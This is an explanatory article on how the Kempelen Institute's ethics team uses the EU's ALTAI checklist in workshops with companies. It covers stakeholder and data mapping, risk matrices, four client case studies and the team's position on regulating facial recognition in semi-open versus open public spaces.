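# How KInIT Assesses the Ethics and Legality of AI Systems: The Work of Matúš Mesarčík, Juraj Podroužek and Colleagues

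## KInIT's ethics team and the EU checklist it works from

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) is an independent, non-profit research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. Most of its researchers work on the technical side of artificial intelligence (AI), but one team studies its ethics and regulation. That team guides companies and research projects through a structured assessment of an AI system. In a series of workshops, the people who build, sell or manage the system work out whom it could harm and what they could change. Juraj Podroužek, a philosopher, leads the team and its ethical work, and Matúš Mesarčík, a lawyer, leads the legal work. The team starts from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020.

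Ethics was part of KInIT's plans from the beginning. In *Meet Juraj Podroužek*, an interview on the institute's website, Podroužek recalls that the founders wanted research and work with industry to address wider social questions, and fairly soon decided on a separate team of people from the social sciences and humanities. The team was meant to help companies and the institute's own researchers turn abstract questions of ethics and regulation into everyday practice. Podroužek did not want "philosophers sitting in the corner criticising everyone else". At first, he and Mária Bieliková, a computer scientist at the institute, did most of the ethics work. They had also meant to cover law from the start, but had to find people who could do this work, and Mesarčík joined only after some time.

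According to his KInIT staff profile, *Juraj Podroužek* (2021), Podroužek earned a doctorate in philosophy at Comenius University in Bratislava, researched semantics and analytic philosophy at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, and worked as an analyst and manager at several technology companies. In recent years he has turned to the ethics of AI and data. He co-founded E-tika, which studies the social effects of digital technology, and sits on the Slovak Committee on the Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI).

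Mesarčík is an associate professor at Comenius University's institute for information technology law and intellectual property law. According to his KInIT profile, he wrote the first textbooks for Slovak university students on data protection and on AI regulation. He has also worked as a privacy consultant at a law firm, advises public authorities on data protection and AI governance, and belongs to the stakeholder expert group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

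### The Ethics Guidelines and the seven requirements

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, to advise it on AI strategy. In April 2019 the group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which define a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines do not cover lawfulness, so they are not legal advice, as Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. The group derived seven requirements for AI systems from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

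The guidelines came with a draft list of questions. From June 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI tested the draft through an online survey, long interviews with organisations and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlaps and separated legal obligations from recommendations, according to its ALTAI website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It presented the finished ALTAI on 17 July 2020.

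ALTAI has one section for each requirement. The sample questions below paraphrase those in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* by Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), a review of the tool.

| Requirement | What it means | A sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and a human can inspect the system, step in or switch it off | Is there a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely? |
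| Technical robustness and safety | The system withstands attack, works accurately and reliably, and has a fallback plan | Has the team defined the risks for each use of the system? |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to them | Can people flag privacy problems with the system? |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with a machine | Can the organisation trace which data led to a given decision? |
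| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities | Is there a strategy against bias in the data and the algorithm? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society and future generations and does not damage the environment | Does the system affect people's work? |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its results, and auditors can examine it | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

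The list of ALTAI's seven requirements in KInIT's own *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) contains a misprint. It omits privacy and data governance, but still has seven entries because diversity is listed separately from non-discrimination and fairness. Later, the paper treats privacy and data governance as one of the seven.

The same paper, whose authors include Mesarčík and Bieliková, contains the team's main argument for building on ALTAI. Bieliková had also helped write *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, according to Literal's catalogue entry for it. The team therefore has inside knowledge of the questionnaire, but its judgement that ALTAI suits the purpose is not fully independent.

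### Filling in the list

Gavornik and colleagues count more than one hundred questions in ALTAI, while *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, gives 63. Many of the 63 have numbered sub-questions, which probably explains the gap. The sections differ a good deal in length; technical robustness and safety has the most questions, followed by diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

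An organisation can complete ALTAI as a PDF or in a web version built by a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. Some questions offer a choice of answers and others take free text. The web version skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant. *How to complete ALTAI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, explains that white questions describe the system, blue questions feed into the recommendations, and in red items the organisation rates its own compliance. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale for these ratings as 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The expert group advises organisations to answer as a mixed team that might include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers.

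At the end, the user gets a spider diagram, with one axis for each requirement, and a list of recommendations. Only the user sees these results. The expert group does not guarantee that a system with good ratings meets the requirements. Radclyffe and colleagues note that users cannot tell how much each question counts towards the result or what happens to their written answers.

Much of the content is very general. One question is "Could the AI system have a negative impact on society at large or democracy?" Developers are unlikely to object to this question, but few could answer it with any confidence. The recommendations are no more specific. Gavornik and colleagues quote one of them, "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system". A developer still has to decide which groups the system might treat unfairly, what would count as fair treatment, and what to change in the software.

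Rajamäki and colleagues saw the effect when they used the web version to assess three European health-care pilots for older people. One pilot concerned neurodegenerative disease, another physical rehabilitation at home, and the third the exchange of health data across borders. The pilots received 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness alone, 17 of which went to at least two pilots. All three were advised to reduce their environmental impact and to enter competitions for AI solutions to that problem. The project partners still called the tool reliable and easy to use, but only one coordinator represented each pilot, so this is weak evidence for or against the tool.

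Borg and colleagues tried ALTAI on a car system that brakes for pedestrians. Most of the questions applied, but not those about people forming unhealthy relationships with the system. They also thought that a supplier of one component could not settle the larger questions about society and the environment alone. Radclyffe and colleagues add that the list does not account for risk, so software for allocating airline seats faces the same standard as software for flying the aircraft. They also object to organisations assessing their own work. Still, they think ALTAI is a real advance because it moved the discussion from principles to the procedures a company has in place.

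Some of this generality is deliberate. The High-Level Expert Group on AI invites organisations to take from ALTAI what fits their system and to add whatever their sector needs. KInIT keeps ALTAI's questions as the core of its assessment and adds an analysis of the people affected, a map of data flows and a method for managing risks.

### ALTAI in 2026

ALTAI has had no second edition. On a page last updated in May 2025, the European Commission still presents the 2020 document as the final list and mentions no successor. The expert group's mandate ended in July 2020, so proposals for improvement have had no obvious recipient. Borg and colleagues wrote theirs for the next revision after the group had disbanded. They asked for versions suited to different stages of a system's life, adaptations to particular industries and fewer redundant questions.

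Researchers still use the 2020 text. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework from October, groups its technical and organisational measures under ALTAI's requirements. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* uses ALTAI as its "procedural anchor" for AI in medicine.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, did not make the list compulsory. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) sets out how the Act's preamble refers to the Ethics Guidelines and how Recital 165 encourages providers, including those of high-risk systems, to adopt further requirements in the spirit of the Guidelines. A recital explains a law but creates no duty. An organisation that uses ALTAI in 2026 therefore does so by choice, and a good result does not show that it has complied with the Act.

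### Voluntary and compulsory assessments

KInIT's procedure is an ethics-based assessment, which Gavornik and colleagues describe as a structured process through which an organisation tries to make its AI system behave consistently with ethical principles or norms. Any organisation may run one, and neither EU data protection law nor the AI Act demands it. Three other assessments resemble it in method but come from legislation:

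- A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) falls to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes it compulsory before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk.
- A conformity assessment falls to the provider of a high-risk AI system. Under the AI Act the provider must check, before the system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements. Most providers may do this themselves.
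- A fundamental rights impact assessment falls to certain deployers, the organisations that put a high-risk system to use. Article 27 of the Act obliges public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and insurance to carry one out, according to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation.

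A bank that buys a credit-scoring system could therefore have to carry out both a DPIA and a fundamental rights impact assessment, while the company that sold it the system has to carry out the conformity assessment. The last two are duties under the AI Act and do not apply yet. CECU gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Article 27 duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but an amendment has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

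The High-Level Expert Group on AI also advised users to assess fundamental rights before answering ALTAI's questions. Its *Fundamental Rights* offers sample questions on discrimination, children, privacy and freedom of expression. This assessment is optional, and Radclyffe and colleagues complain that a company can skip it, or do badly in it, without significantly affecting its ALTAI result.

### Ethics by design

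Podroužek describes the team's mission as bringing ethics into the design of AI, which makes its work part of a wider movement called ethics by design. In this approach, developers consider ethics systematically while they design and build a technology, instead of leaving it to a review of the finished product. The European Parliament endorsed the idea for AI in a 2019 resolution. Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, then developed a full method, which became the basis for the EU's ethics guidance for the research projects it funds.

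In that method, a team first checks the aims of a planned system against a set of core moral values. It then turns each value into requirements for the system and each requirement into concrete tasks, decides where each task fits into its usual workflow, and carries the tasks out. For example, transparency requires that users know they are dealing with an AI system, so one task is to design a notice or an acceptance form. Good design makes an ethical result more likely but cannot guarantee it, since much depends on how people later use the product.

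SHERPA and SIENNA gave engineers ready-made tasks because most engineers have no training in ethical analysis. They reserved open-ended deliberation, with an ethicist's help, for unusual problems. KInIT relies on deliberation much more. Podroužek says in the KInIT interview that the team wanted, at least initially, to avoid lists of questions that a partner fills in and an expert then marks. In its workshops, developers meet with sales staff and sometimes company directors, and they build the arguments themselves. The aim is to develop what he calls moral sensitivity, the ability to notice a moral problem, see whom it affects and ask what to do about it. The team uses ALTAI's questions to prompt discussion, and participants may leave with a register of ethical and social risks, like those companies already keep for security.

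## How an assessment is run, from stakeholders to countermeasures

In 2022, Gavornik and colleagues knew of no established procedure for putting ALTAI into practice. Earlier studies had mostly proposed clearer questions or tried the list in a single field, such as driver assistance or health care. Gavornik and colleagues therefore wrote a position paper describing the steps KInIT's team had learned to follow in its own workshops. They argued from experience and did not test whether companies that follow these steps end up with better systems. KInIT's short reports on individual companies add some detail on how assessments begin and end.

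In outline, a company chooses its participants, lists the people its system affects, maps its data, discusses ALTAI's questions, scores the risks that come up and assigns tasks.

### Choosing the participants

The company picks employees from different roles and names one of them project owner, who prepares each session with KInIT's facilitators. KInIT's *ELV.AI*, a report on software that moderates online comments, lists the chief executive and the heads of technology, marketing and sales as participants. KInIT's *Xolution*, on software that automates business processes, lists a senior developer and a tester as well as executives. The mix is useful because a sales manager knows what the company promises its customers, while a tester knows where the product fails. Both companies had already named some ethical concerns before the workshops, so the facilitators could start from those. Each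 assessment took six meetings over five or six months, which is far more time than an online questionnaire takes.

The EU expert group also recommends a mixed team, but leaves each organisation to decide how that team should proceed. KInIT's preparation fills part of this gap. Gavornik and colleagues admit they have not yet settled how to manage a company's expectations and goals at the start. A company that hopes for a certificate may lose interest when it receives a list of tasks instead. Junior staff may also hesitate to criticise a product in front of the chief executive, and KInIT's reports do not mention separate sessions for them.

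### Mapping the people affected

ALTAI covers stakeholder participation under diversity and fairness, and one of its opening questions distinguishes only between end users, "subjects" and society. Gavornik and colleagues consider these categories too broad. Their workshops start with a list of direct stakeholders, who design, use or manage the system, and indirect stakeholders, who do none of these things but are still affected by it. Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. In the Xolution assessment, they included the relatives of end users and the competitors of the company's clients, both of whom ALTAI would include under "society".

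The participants then place every group on a matrix. One axis shows how much foreseeable benefit or harm the system brings to the group, and the other shows how aware of or sensitive to these effects the group is. This divides the groups into four segments, and the company plans its communication with each segment separately. The company also uses the matrix to see whom its later changes will affect.

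The content-moderation case illustrates two of the segments. Annotators, who label comments for the system, were highly affected and well aware of it, so KInIT advised the company to involve them from early in development. Social media users were also highly affected but knew little about the effects. KInIT advised finding out how these users saw the system's impact on their lives, even if they took no direct part in the work.

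This step is weakened by having employees estimate the position of people who are absent. The groups with low awareness are also the least likely to notice a mistake and correct it. The impact axis also combines benefits with harms, so a group that gains a great deal from a system could land in the same place as one that loses a great deal, although the company owes them very different treatment.

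### Mapping the data

ALTAI's privacy questions are mostly general, such as whether the organisation has considered the privacy implications of the data it uses over the system's life. A team can answer yes without having found any problem, and Gavornik and colleagues often saw that such questions did not reveal specific issues. Their remedy is to draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and which stakeholders each flow concerns.

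They suggest using the Data Ecosystem Map for the drawing, a tool from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit. According to ODI's *Data ecosystem mapping*, the map shows how the actors in a data ecosystem exchange value, including the people the data affects as well as those who manage or use it. The printed guide, ODI's *Data Ecosystem Mapping* (2019), has four steps: drawing the actors, adding the "formal" exchanges between them, adding the "soft" exchanges, and looking for opportunities.

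The ODI designed that last step to find new benefits, such as more open data or common standards. KInIT uses its workshops to look for harms, so the team has to add its own questions about whether each source is reliable, appropriate and fairly used. The team can also analyse how each flow affects the rights of the people concerned. The participants get a diagram they can use to point out problems.

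A map can only show the flows that participants know about, and a supplier may not have told them where its training data came from. Maps also become outdated. Gavornik and colleagues give the example of companies collecting public data from the internet, which people may have accepted a few years ago but object to now.

### Using ALTAI's questions

The group turns to ALTAI only once it has the list of stakeholders and the data map. Participants refer to both as they use ALTAI's questions to discuss what could go wrong and for whom, and they write down the risks. This step is meant to make up for the vagueness of ALTAI's recommendations.

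Podroužek explained the need for guidance in *Data ethicist Juraj Podroužek* (2022), an interview with Innovatrics, a client. Some questions make little sense to a company that does not know the concepts behind them, and an expert can relate them to situations in which people use the product. Honest answers take time, and without that help, he said, a company "can just click through it".

The discussion can still miss risks that no question covers if the group treats the questionnaire as a complete list of topics. It can also uncover more problems than a company can handle at once. In the same interview, Podroužek said the team had found over 30 moral and societal problems in one facial recognition system.

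### The risk matrix and a worked example

The team puts such a list in order by entering each risk in a risk matrix. Gavornik and colleagues published three entries from the matrix for a facial recognition system. The integrators in the table are outside companies that build the system into a customer's site.

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Action | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
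| Forced recognition: people cannot avoid biometric identification | People whose faces the system captures, informed or not | 5 | 4 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for integrators, such as a separate entrance with conventional access |
| Lack of awareness: people do not know why a place uses facial recognition | People whose faces the system captures, informed or not; society | 4 | 4 | Act | Tell people about the technology before they enter, and what to expect before they opt in |
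| Over-reliance: people trust the machine instead of their own judgement | Operators and integrators | 4 | 3 | Influence | Courses for operators and partners on unusual cases; guidelines on accuracy in specific uses |

These countermeasures are much more useful than advice to "ensure fairness", because someone can write the course or put up the notice, and someone else can check that it exists.

The scores are harder to use because Gavornik and colleagues do not explain what a 4 or a 5 stands for, how to combine likelihood with impact, or what "Act" and "Influence" mean. Multiplying the two scores, a common method, would give 20 for forced recognition, 16 for lack of awareness and 12 for over-reliance. These products are calculated from the published scores and are not a ranking by KInIT.

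The choice of formula doesn't change the order of these three risks, because forced recognition scores at least as high as lack of awareness on both scales, and lack of awareness scores at least as high as over-reliance. Adding the scores, for example, gives 9, 8 and 7. The formula can change the order when one risk scores higher on likelihood and another scores higher on impact. An imaginary leak of face data with likelihood 2 and impact 5 would score 10 by multiplication, which puts it below over-reliance, but 7 by addition, which ties the two. A company that always deals with the most severe harm first would put the leak at the top.

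Small disagreements over scores also matter. If the workshop had given over-reliance an impact of 4, its product would have equalled that of lack of awareness. The scores rank the risks but don't measure how far apart they are, so a product of 20 does not mean that forced recognition is 25% worse than a risk with a product of 16.

Even with an agreed ranking, the company would not know what to do first. Forced recognition ranks highest, but the maker of the software can only recommend a second entrance, and an integrator may ignore the recommendation. "Influence" may mean that a countermeasure depends on people outside the company, as both entries with that label do. "Act" would then cover what the company can do itself. This reading does not fit perfectly, because a notice at the door also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the building. A notice is cheap and could reasonably come first,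 but it would not address forced recognition, since a person who has read it may still have no other way in. The published entries also lack a second score for the risk that remains after the countermeasure, so readers cannot see how much improvement the team expected.

In the content-moderation case, KInIT sorted risks into levels such as "High" and "Very High", but its report does not explain how. Interoperable Europe's *ethical matrix*, published on a European Commission website for public-sector technology, does include a rule for scoring ethical principles. For each principle and type of stakeholder, the assessors take the geometric average of their individual scores, which for a 2 and a 5 is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. They then take the ordinary average across the types of stakeholder, and a coordinator works through large disagreements with the team. The averages are only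 as reliable as the assessors' judgements, but an outsider can check how the assessors calculated them. KInIT could publish such a rule without disclosing any client's risks.

### Turning countermeasures into tasks

ALTAI's recommendations don't specify who should carry them out, so KInIT's procedure ends by assigning each countermeasure to a responsible role. In KInIT's *Seesame*, on a tool that judges the sentiment of social media posts, a manager at the client explains that the tasks go into the product backlog, the developers' list of pending work. The ethical tasks are therefore listed with the team's other work instead of in a separate document.

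Work on countermeasures also competes with new features that customers have paid for, and those features may always take priority. The countermeasures may also fail. KInIT advised both Xolution and the content-moderation company to validate theirs after the workshops, so the assessments ended before anyone knew whether the changes would help. Gavornik and colleagues say that turning general recommendations into specific tasks still needs work. They want ethical assessment to continue through development and use, because a new data source or a new kind of customer can make an old matrix wrong.

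### Facilitators or self-assessment

ALTAI is designed for organisations to use on their own, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. Employees also know their product better than any outsider. Gavornik and colleagues still want outside facilitators to clarify ambiguous questions and to help when two requirements conflict.

Stahl and Leach (2022) provide some evidence on the unaided use of ALTAI in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*. They applied it to the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, EU-funded programme in neuroscience and computing with more than 500 researchers. Both worked on the project's ethics, but their test was independent of ALTAI's developers and of KInIT. They adapted the questions into an online survey, which researchers filled in individually.

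Of the 115 responses they analysed, 75 came from people who said they did not work with AI. Another 26 came from people who did but said their system was not designed to interact with humans in ways that could affect them or society. The survey ended there for both groups, so the respondents' own judgement kept 101 of the 115 from reaching the questions about ethics.

The remaining 14 showed some awareness of the issues. They described tests for accuracy, for example, and a planned shutdown mechanism for a robot arm. But many answers dismissed or deferred the problem. Several respondents wrote that risks would depend on the eventual application. One answered the question about misuse with "Literally anything can be used for malicious purposes". Another acknowledged that the data came from particular regions but denied that this raised any issue of discrimination. One of the four who reported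 no ethics procedures wrote that ethics had played no part in development because training a neural network raised "no ethical concerns".

Stahl and Leach conclude that ALTAI can prompt researchers to think about ethics but offers little help in solving the problems they find or judging when a solution is good enough. They recommend using it with other measures.

A facilitator could have challenged these answers by asking which regions were missing and which patients that might harm. In that respect the survey supports Podroužek's warning about clicking through, but it is weak evidence that facilitators help. Only 14 people answered in full, many at a stage of research when the uses of their work were still unclear, and there was no facilitated group for comparison. They also answered alone, whereas ALTAI's instructions call for a mixed team. Colleagues who discussed the questions without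 an outsider might have done just as well.

KInIT has not published such a comparison either. In a 2024 conference abstract, *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, Gavornik and Podroužek call for consistent methods to measure how the workshops affect participants' moral sensitivity. Facilitators are also not always outsiders. KInIT's ethics team used Seesame to assess a sentiment tool that the institute's own language researchers had helped build.

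### Ethics shopping and ethics bluewashing

Gavornik and colleagues also expect facilitators to guard against two kinds of abuse, using terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Ethics shopping means choosing only the principles that require the least change. For example, a maker of facial recognition software might adopt transparency, which only requires a notice, but ignore autonomy, which requires an entrance without facial recognition. Ethics bluewashing means appearing ethical through superficial measures or unsupported claims, such as advertising a product as trustworthy because its makers once attended a workshop.

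The team thinks that ALTAI's vague questions and recommendations contribute to both abuses. Nobody can disprove a company's claim to have "mechanisms to ensure fairness", but people can check whether a separate entrance exists. A facilitator who takes the group through all seven requirements also makes it harder to skip an awkward one. Gavornik and colleagues claim only that specific risks and countermeasures can "at least partially" combat the two abuses.

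That caution is justified, because the company still decides which countermeasures to carry out and can pick the ones that suit it, as it might otherwise have done with principles. A specific countermeasure also prevents bluewashing only if outsiders know about it. KInIT's reports on the content-moderation and process-automation companies summarise the risks and quote satisfied participants, but they do not list the countermeasures, so readers cannot hold either company to them.

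The most serious limit the team admits is that the people most affected seldom take part. In the facial recognition example, the risk with the highest scores falls on people who walk past a camera, while the workshop participants represent the company. Gavornik and colleagues call direct participation a challenge and say they have yet to develop specific practices for engaging stakeholders. In the content-moderation case, KInIT recommended later workshops where stakeholders, including indirect ones who are highly affected, would check the results. Such workshops could correct a wrong score, but the employees would already have decided which risks to discuss.

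### Z-Inspection's panel of experts

Z-Inspection, a process that an international network of researchers developed from the same EU guidelines, gives outsiders a much larger role. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) draws on five assessments, four of them in health care. The organisation responsible for the system takes part, but a panel does most of the work. The panel ideally has 10 to 20 members, including doctors or other specialists in the system's field, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. They are unpaid, and the organisation makes no financial contribution. The panel checks for conflicts of interest before it begins, and where an outside vendor had built the system, the vendor was kept off the panel.

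The panel also asks organisations for precise claims backed by evidence, because Vetter and colleagues noticed that the organisations tended to control how their systems' use was described. KInIT's published procedure has no such step, and its facilitators depend largely on what employees tell them.

The two methods also use the EU requirements at different points. KInIT's participants start from ALTAI's questions. In Z-Inspection, groups of experts first describe the problems in their own disciplines' terms and only then match them to the seven requirements, so the list is less likely to limit what they notice. But this also makes the process more complex. In one assessment, more than 40 experts found over 50 issues, which proved too many for one person to combine by hand. KInIT's workshops are smaller, and the people who find a problem are often the ones who can change the product.

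Z-Inspection also reserves places on the panel for representatives of the people affected. In the health-care assessments, patient representatives filled this role. Vetter and colleagues still think assessors need to experiment further with whether and how to involve the people a system affects.

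## Four company assessments and what is known of their effects

KInIT has published short accounts of its work with four companies. Each describes the system and the main risks and quotes someone from the company, but none gives the year.

| Company | System | Date | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics | SmartFace, facial recognition | Probably before April 2022 | Series of workshops |
| Seesame | Sentiment analysis of social media posts | Unknown, probably after Innovatrics | Series of workshops |
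| Xolution | X-bot, automation of business processes | January to May, year unknown | Six meetings with seven staff and three facilitators |
| Elv.ai | Moderation of online comments | April to September, probably 2024 | Six meetings with seven staff and four facilitators |

The Elv.ai assessment has the firmest date. KInIT's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) lists it among the successes of Hopero, an innovation hub that helps companies try out AI. Hopero began offering services only at the end of 2023, according to KInIT's *Annual Report 2023* (2026). The date for Innovatrics comes from a March 2022 interview in which Podroužek mentioned a finished assessment of an unnamed facial recognition system. Innovatrics's SmartFace is the only such system among the four cases. Adrian Gavornik is listed as a research intern on the SmartFace team and as an ethics specialist on the Seesame team, so the Seesame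 assessment probably came later.

### Innovatrics and Seesame

Innovatrics' SmartFace identifies people for access control, surveillance and video investigation. KInIT's facilitators met company employees who work on different stages of its development. The main issues were transparency, public awareness and human dignity, according to KInIT's *Innovatrics*. Peter Martis, the company's head of global sales, wanted ground rules for every place where people encounter the technology, so that people would know why it is there, what benefits it brings and what to do if they feel uncomfortable.

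The public relations agency Seesame wanted to use AI to understand conversations on social media, and KInIT helped build a sentiment tool for this. Researchers from Seesame and KInIT discussed the tool, found risks to explainability, accuracy and human autonomy, and planned how to reduce them. Juraj Caránek, a partner at the agency, told KInIT that Seesame no longer considered only the legal side of software, but also how a data leak, for example, could affect people's lives.

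### Xolution

X-bot automates whole business processes instead of single tasks. To do so, it analyses emails, support tickets, chat conversations and manuals. Before the workshops, Xolution worried that the system could stifle competition, that people could lose control of it and that nobody could properly explain or predict what it did.

Most of the risks in KInIT's summary concern privacy, technical robustness and human oversight. One is a chilling effect, in which employees may write less freely once they know that software reads their messages. Another is that people may trust X-bot too much or credit it with understanding it does not have. Researchers call the latter the Eliza effect, after a chatbot from the 1960s. The summary also mentions discrimination and the loss of workers' skills.

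None of these risks concerns competition, although KInIT counts the competitors of Xolution's clients among the strongly affected groups. The participants may have decided that the risk was small, or ALTAI may have drawn their attention elsewhere, since none of its seven requirements is about competition.

### Elv.ai

Elv.ai combines software with human moderators to find and hide hate speech, disinformation and offensive language in comments. Its customers include media and public service organisations. Before the assessment, the company had named censorship, data privacy, unfair classification of users and over-reliance on the software as possible problems.

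The workshops produced a list with 2 "Very High" and 18 "High" risks. KInIT does not publish the list or identify these 20 risks, but it does give examples by requirement:

- **Technical robustness and safety:** custom blacklists, wrong categorisation of users, and hiding too many comments.
- **Transparency:** users who only partly know what the system can do, or do not know that AI is involved.
- **Privacy and data governance:** data from minors, group privacy, and the handling and sharing of sensitive personal data.
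- **Societal and environmental well-being:** harm to annotators' well-being, and deliberate misinterpretation.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** no clear definition of fairness, language bias, and data that represent some groups poorly.
- **Human agency and oversight:** over-reliance on the system's decisions.

Most of the problems fell under the first three headings. KInIT does not explain the individual entries, but some are easy to picture. For example, a public body with its own blacklist could block words that its critics often use. KInIT gives no examples under accountability for either Elv.ai or Xolution. This is surprising for a moderation system, because someone must answer to users whose comments it wrongly hides.

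The risk to well-being concerns the annotators, whom the company calls "elfs". Reading abuse can wear people down, and better software does not necessarily spare them. More human review could reduce wrongly hidden comments, but it would also expose more people to the worst ones. KInIT advised involving the annotators early, but it does not mention an annotator among the seven workshop participants. It gives the roles of only four, all executives.

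KInIT put Elv.ai's clients, the moderators and administrators, and the application providers in the same segment as social media users, as groups that were highly affected but little aware of it. This low awareness is a practical problem because some of these people work with the system. For example, a moderator who does not know that the software misclassifies irony has little reason to check a sarcastic comment that it has hidden. KInIT advised Elv.ai to write transparency notes explaining the system's benefits and limits in suitable language, and to give its own employees checklists and guidelines.

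The participants also debated the conflict between freedom of speech and the audience's right to protection from misinformation. If Elv.ai hides a false claim about a vaccine, its author cannot take part in the discussion and other users cannot reply, but if the comment stays, some readers may believe it. A stricter filter catches more false claims but hides more legitimate comments, so better accuracy can ease the conflict but not remove it. Someone still has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer may differ between a newspaper and a government office. KInIT does not report what the participants decided.

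### Facial recognition in public spaces

In *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces*, Solarova, Podroužek and colleagues (2022) oppose a general ban. The EU's AI Act, then a draft, defined a public space as any physical place open to the public, regardless of who owned it, and so put streets in the same category as airports.

Solarova and colleagues want to distinguish open public spaces from semi-open ones. Anyone can enter an open space, such as a street or a square. A semi-open space has some entry controls, and people may expect an identity check there. The paper compares three semi-open spaces with open streets and rates how well a countermeasure to each of four risks would work.

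| Risk | Countermeasure | Airports, offices and stadiums | Open streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not know what the technology is for | Inform them before they enter | Good | Poor |
| People cannot avoid facial recognition | Provide a separate entrance with conventional access | Good | Poor |
| The operator keeps the data and uses them for something else | Store data for less time and keep detailed logs | Good | Good |
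| People lose autonomy and the right to be heard | Offer facial recognition only as an alternative to traditional identification | Good | Poor |

The first two countermeasures closely resemble those in the risk matrix that KInIT published for a facial recognition system.

Passengers expect checks at an airport, but someone who refuses a face scan may worry about looking suspicious. Solarova and colleagues therefore want the alternative to scanning to have equal standing, and suggest deleting passengers' data after take-off. An office can automatically erase the data of people it turns away. A stadium needs to keep images only of people it has banned for violence, on an offline system. A human can check a match before staff refuse anyone entry.

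A street has no entrance where an operator could put up a notice or offer another way in. Solarova and colleagues mention smartphone notifications as one way to warn people, but letting people opt out would defeat the purpose of watching everyone who passes. People who fear being recognized may also stay away from protests.

These ratings are the team's judgements, not test results, and the identical scores for the three semi-open places don't reflect some problems. An employee may feel as much pressure to accept a face scan as an airline passenger does. At a stadium, a banned fan would choose the entrance without cameras, so staff there would have to check everyone against the list by other means. Shopping centres and railway stations are also hard to classify, because people walk in freely and don't expect to identify themselves.

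The paper concludes that the law should treat semi-open and open spaces differently. Solarova and colleagues accept a prohibition where no countermeasure could balance a technology's risks. They do not explicitly call for one on open streets, though three of their four ratings would support it.

The EU's data protection authorities and several digital rights groups supported a wider ban, and the European Parliament called for one in a non-binding resolution. Their main concern was mass surveillance, and Solarova and colleagues supply some of the evidence for it. In Cologne, cameras analysed thousands of people a day, but less than 0.1% of the recordings had any value as evidence. Facial recognition has also made more mistakes with darker-skinned people, who would therefore be falsely accused more often.

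A ban is also easier to enforce than a set of conditions, because visitors can see a camera but cannot tell whether the company has deleted their face data. Solarova and colleagues propose audits and oversight bodies that could check this, but their case for regulation by type of space depends on how well those checks work. However, a general ban would also rule out uses that people can easily refuse, such as a face scan at an office door when another door has no scanner.

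In the interview with Innovatrics, Podroužek said that mass surveillance and manipulation are inherently incompatible with trustworthy AI, since nobody can watch a whole population and respect its privacy. He thinks very few uses of biometrics are inherently wrong. For other uses, he prefers to assess and reduce the risks before a product reaches the market. He thinks biometrics should be allowed at airports if the operator has dealt with the risks beforehand.

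He also took public fear of the technology seriously. He said that facial recognition intrudes on people's physical space and lets their bodies "talk" in their place, and that Eastern Europeans remember constant spying by the state. Companies have to earn trust by explaining what their technology does and does not do, and he could imagine a seal of trustworthiness like the labels on organic food.

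The 2022 paper declares as a conflict of interest that Innovatrics, which sells facial recognition, is a partner of KInIT. KInIT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Innovatrics and Seesame among the five companies that gave most of that year's corporate support, as they did in 2024. In 2022, basic funding supplied 75.8% of KInIT's income, and most of that funding came from donations. KInIT does not publish how much came from Innovatrics. A general ban would have reduced the company's business, so readers have reason to examine the paper's argument closely. The poor ratings for street surveillance, however, count in the team's favour, because SmartFace is also a surveillance product.

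### What changed at the companies

KInIT's public accounts of the four cases contain no full risk list, no follow-up and no example of a product that changed. The companies may have made changes without announcing them, and they have good reasons to keep a list of their products' weaknesses private. But outsiders cannot tell whether Elv.ai wrote its transparency notes or whether Seesame's developers finished the tasks on their list.

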